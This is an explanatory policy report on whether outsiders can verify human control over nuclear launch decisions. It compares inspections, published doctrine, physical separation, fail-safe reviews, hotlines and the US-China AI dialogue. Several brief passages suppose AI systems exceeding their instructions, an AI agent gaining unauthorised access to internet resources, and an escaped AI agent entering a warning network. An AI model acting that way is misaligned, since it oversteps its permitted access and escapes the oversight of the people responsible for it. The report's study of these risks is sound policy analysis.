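No outsider can currently confirm that a nuclear-armed state keeps a human in its launch decisions, and no known method of inspection could prove it. Satellites can count silos, but human control depends on software and procedures, which a government can change quickly and has strong reasons to hide. Some proposals could still make an accidental launch less likely or give a rival partial evidence of restraint. The United States and China could discuss a few of them in their new dialogue on AI, although neither government is known to have put nuclear use on the agenda. North Korea has made no pledge of human control. Reducing its fear of a decapitation strike would probably help more than a declaration, but would also be much harder to achieve.

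### Silos and software

Governments can learn a lot about each other's missiles from a distance. Liang (2026) reports Pentagon estimates that China has loaded missiles into about 100 silos at its new north-western bases and has a little over 600 warheads. The Pentagon also detected China launching several long-range missiles in "quick succession" in December 2024. But outside observers of such a test cannot tell whether an officer or a computer gave the order.

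New START added inspections and exchanges of data between the United States and Russia, though both had stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Those methods would not have helped much with launch decisions. Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that AI in command systems is hard to monitor through inspections or telemetry, the data a missile transmits in a test flight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's weapons.

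Inspectors would have to establish that no path leads from a sensor to a launch order without a human act. A single hidden path would break a promise of human control, whereas inspectors counting missiles can tolerate small errors, because one hidden missile among 400 hardly changes the balance. Suppose a country has 250 command systems, as the United States is estimated to have, and one contains an automatic trigger. Inspectors who examined 25 systems at random, and never missed a trigger, would have a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 225 for a 90% chance. They would have no chance if the government left that system off the list it gave them.

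Inspectors could check whether anyone had altered a program by recording its "hash", a short string of characters computed from the code, and comparing it with the hash on their next visit. Changing even one character of the code would almost certainly change the hash. But inspectors would have to trust the computer that calculated it, and they would learn nothing from a matching hash about a program on another machine.

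An automatic launch system would take years to build and test, which gives spies time to notice it, but a government could switch it on in moments. Perimeter was mostly off in peacetime, so an inspector would usually have found a system that could not launch. A government could also remove human judgement without changing the software, by ordering a bunker crew to launch whenever its checklist was complete. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter's crew comes from retired officers and engineers, which suggests human sources may be more useful than inspections.

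### The transparency dilemma

To prove that people were in control, a government would have to reveal where they worked, how warnings reached them and how their orders travelled. An enemy could use the same information to kill them, cut their communications or feed them false warnings. Kimball refers readers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's article on the subject, *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Today, December 2025).

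AI makes the dilemma worse. A government could disclose a simple rule like Perimeter's and keep the location of the sensors secret. A trained model has no comparable rule to publish. To show how the model behaved, its owner would have to let a rival test it or give the rival a copy, and the rival could then search for decoys the model ignored or false signals it took for an attack.

The risk of disclosure also varies by state. Britain could reveal much about its letters of last resort without helping anyone find its patrolling submarine, but a state with a few missiles and one command bunker could lose its ability to retaliate if it disclosed the bunker's position. So the governments with the strongest motive to automate would often have the most to lose from openness.

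Experts from the five NPT nuclear powers discussed the problem in Geneva in December 2024. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), transparency would be ideal, but it would need "robust verification measures which do not appear practical in the short term".

Scientists working on warhead dismantlement have tried to solve a similar problem with an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead and displays only "pass" or "fail". In principle, a comparable device could confirm, without revealing the circuits, that a launch system needed human input. Nobody appears to have demonstrated one for nuclear command. The host would have to trust that the device leaked nothing, and the inspector would have to trust that the host had not rigged it.

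A government trying to frighten its rivals by pretending to have an automatic launch system would also not want inspectors to prove that a human was in control.

### The proposals compared

Most of the proposals aim to prevent accidents or misunderstandings, and few would expose deliberate cheating. The list of objectors in the last column is partly a judgement based on how governments have behaved so far.

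| Measure | What it could detect or prevent | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Governments using the same words for different systems | Less freedom to automate | Russia, which opposes putting "meaningful human control" in agreements |
| Published doctrine | Contradictions between policy and training, spending or exercises | Some secrecy | States that disclose little, such as China and Israel |
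| Physical separation | A software error or intruder causing a launch directly | Slower orders | Planners who want connected networks |
| Internal fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses that a state's own leaders do not know about | Access to secrets and scarce experts | Armed services under review |
| Standing expert group | Vague or inconsistent answers | Repeated disclosure | States that opposed continued UN discussion |
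| Incident hotline | An accident that looks like an attack | Small | Officials who fear speaking without orders |
| Limits on suppliers' models | Use of a particular company's AI in launch systems | Lost tools and contracts | Defence ministries |
| Postures that allow more time | A hurried launch on a false warning | Possible loss of missiles in silos | Commanders and legislators who want missiles ready |

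### Definitions, red lines and doctrine

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for the American and Chinese governments. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

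According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants red lines that stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. These rules would extend human control to some of the non-nuclear attacks that existing pledges leave out, but compliance would be just as hard to check. A victim who found hostile code in a warning network could not tell from the code whether an officer had approved the attack. Sisson also accepts that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions.

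Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. They would need to define "NC3" as well. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while in the United States it also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A ban on some use of AI "in NC3" could therefore cover different equipment in each country.

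The unofficial dialogue has already produced parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. Turning these into a definition both governments accept would be harder, because a precise definition would settle whether a machine may act on an order given hours earlier. A definition alone would not reveal a breach, but it would give an intelligence analyst, or an officer who suspected one, a standard to compare the system with. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

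The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wants nuclear powers to define AI terms publicly and publish doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons. A doctrine could state who must act, and when, without revealing where that person is located. Outsiders could then check budgets, manuals and exercises for anything that contradicts the doctrine. If a government said officers always confirmed a launch but stopped training them to do it, rivals would have reason to question the claim.

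A government can publish a doctrine without waiting for a treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, when the American and Soviet leaders each announced that they would withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons. Like a published doctrine, those withdrawals had no formal verification, but intelligence services could watch the weapons and bases involved. They would have much less to observe if a government announced a new doctrine on software.

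### Separation and fail-safe reviews

Kimball's proposal would physically separate early-warning AI from the equipment that sends launch orders. The software could display an alert, but no cable or radio link would connect it to that equipment. A person would have to read the alert and enter an order on a different system. A false detection or a hacked model could still mislead that person, but the software could not send the order itself.

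Kimball also wants automated "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approves it. If these were software, they would be less reliable than a missing cable, because engineers would have to check them as carefully as the system they guarded.

Separation would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent cheating. A government that decided to automate could reconnect the systems, and inspectors who found no cable could not rule out a hidden radio link. The rule would also have to define where the launch system ends, which is hard because many conventional networks feed into NC3. American plans favour more connection. In 2024 General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

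A fail-safe review would look for such connections from the inside. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic assessments of how well a state's nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led one for the United States in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

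Past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement remained central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may invalidate all three assumptions. It also says the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review would need both kinds of expert and would have to cover intelligence and targeting software as well as the launch system.

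Reviews avoid most of the transparency dilemma because governments keep the findings to themselves, but that also means they offer a rival little proof. A government could announce that it had held a review and describe the questions asked, but a rival would still have to take its word for the answers. Reviews are mainly useful for finding automation that a state's own leaders never meant to approve. For example, even if Moscow never found out, a president would want to know that a data feed had become, unnoticed, the only source for a nuclear warning.

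### Reporting to an expert group

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing multilateral group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what safeguards they have adopted. The experts could ask the same questions each year and compare the answers. They might ask, for example, whether any weapon could launch if no one with authority acted after a warning. If a state that had answered "no" later refused to answer, the change would be informative, though a refusal would not prove that such a system existed.

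The group would have no power to inspect command centres, so a determined government could lie to it. It would also face the opposition that resolution 80/23 met at the UN. A smaller group made up of nuclear powers might get more detailed answers, but states without nuclear weapons would have to rely on whatever its members chose to publish.

### Hotlines

A hotline cannot reveal an automatic launch system, but it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. According to War on the Rocks, the two countries agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which also began handling cyber incidents in 2013. In 2016, President Obama used this link to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

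Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China, so that one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two militaries already have a crisis line, but Chinese officials did not take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. A nuclear alert may leave only minutes to act, but Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

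Even if someone answered, they might not believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. After a cyber incident, the caller could support the claim by helping the victim find and remove the hostile code. If a missile were in flight, the caller could name the missile's target and ask the other side to wait, but could offer little proof that no more were coming.

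### The US-China "Super Intelligence" dialogue

The official dialogue began with an agreement between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold an exchange by November and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel.

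The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, points out that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The American experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to deal with dangers other than nuclear launch. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

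Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command. If an escaped AI agent entered a warning network, this would help the government it came from identify it before the other side assumed an attack. Such communication would not help anyone find out whether the warning network could launch a missile by itself.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described a similarly broad agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said both governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, quotes no reference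 to nuclear weapons in its report on the speech, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) says that Bessent expected the dialogue to advance at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The United States said that month that the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. But by 5 December neither government appeared to have published an account of a session of the dialogue, or to have said that one had covered nuclear use. Officials may have discussed nuclear use privately, but that cannot reassure anyone outside the talks.

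McGuire, the former White House official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. The two sides could still use the dialogue to compare what each meant by the Lima sentence, or to agree that an incident affecting nuclear command must go straight to their leaders. Neither step would require them to open a command centre to the other.

### Limits on suppliers' models

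AI companies could forbid customers from connecting their models to launch systems and refuse contracts that required it. These limits might keep an unreliable language model out of a system a military was building in a hurry. They would also add a second group of people who could notice a breach and object.

But a company may be unable to see how a government uses its model on a secret, isolated network. A government could switch to another supplier, train its own model or use one whose weights are public. It could also build a trigger like Perimeter's without AI. Kimball says the leaders of the companies profiting from AI "cannot be counted on", though they have a moral responsibility to help. Supplier limits could add to a legal ban but would be a poor substitute for one, especially in a state whose companies cannot refuse its government.

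### More time to decide

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation. A leader who could wait a day would be much less likely to launch because of a false alarm, no matter how much software had shaped the warning. This change would also weaken the argument that people are too slow to decide.

Parts of a promise of human control would be easier to check than any rule about software. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, returning them would take hours or days, and satellites might detect the trucks carrying them. In a crisis, however, a rival might interpret these movements as preparation for an attack. A state that relied on missiles in silos would also risk losing many of them if it waited to launch.

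Current policy is moving away from slower postures. Liang reports that a law Trump signed in December 2025 requires the United States to keep at least 400 land-based missiles "operationally available" indefinitely. In a November 2025 white paper, China said it was improving its nuclear forces' early warning and "rapid response". Slower postures would also not rule out every automatic system, because a state could give up launching on warning and still build a machine to retaliate after its leaders had died.

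### States that have made no pledge

Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so definitions, published doctrine and reports to an expert group would probably not cover it. It could still carry out an internal fail-safe review, since it would not have to tell anyone. Allies could share methods for such a review without asking to see the results. Pakistan set a partial precedent when it accepted American help with nuclear security after 2001, though Pakistani officials worried that American technology inside their weapons might contain a secret off switch.

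North Korea's case is different because its law already threatens an "automatic" strike. A statement that officers would carry out that strike might reassure its neighbours about a computer error. But no one could verify the statement, and Kim might think it weakened the threat. The statement also would not reduce his fear of a decapitation strike.

Su and colleagues say that a state can be pushed towards more automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. This is a reason to put reducing North Korea's fear ahead of seeking a promise of human control from it. South Korea and the United States could stop talking publicly about killing the leadership, avoid exercises that rehearse it, and tell Pyongyang in advance about missile tests and large movements of aircraft. North Korea could see some of these changes for itself. The two Koreas also have hotlines, although North Korea stopped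 answering the South's calls in April 2023.

South Korea would have good reasons to object. Its threat against North Korea's leadership is meant to deter Kim from using nuclear weapons first, and making him feel safer might make him bolder. Kim also could not verify a promise not to attack him, because the missiles that could kill him would remain and he could not inspect the plans for using them. American and Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders have made such a promise harder to believe. Quieter exercises and advance notice of tests would be easiest to defend in Seoul, because they would reduce the chance of a false alarm while leaving South Korea able to respond to a real attack.
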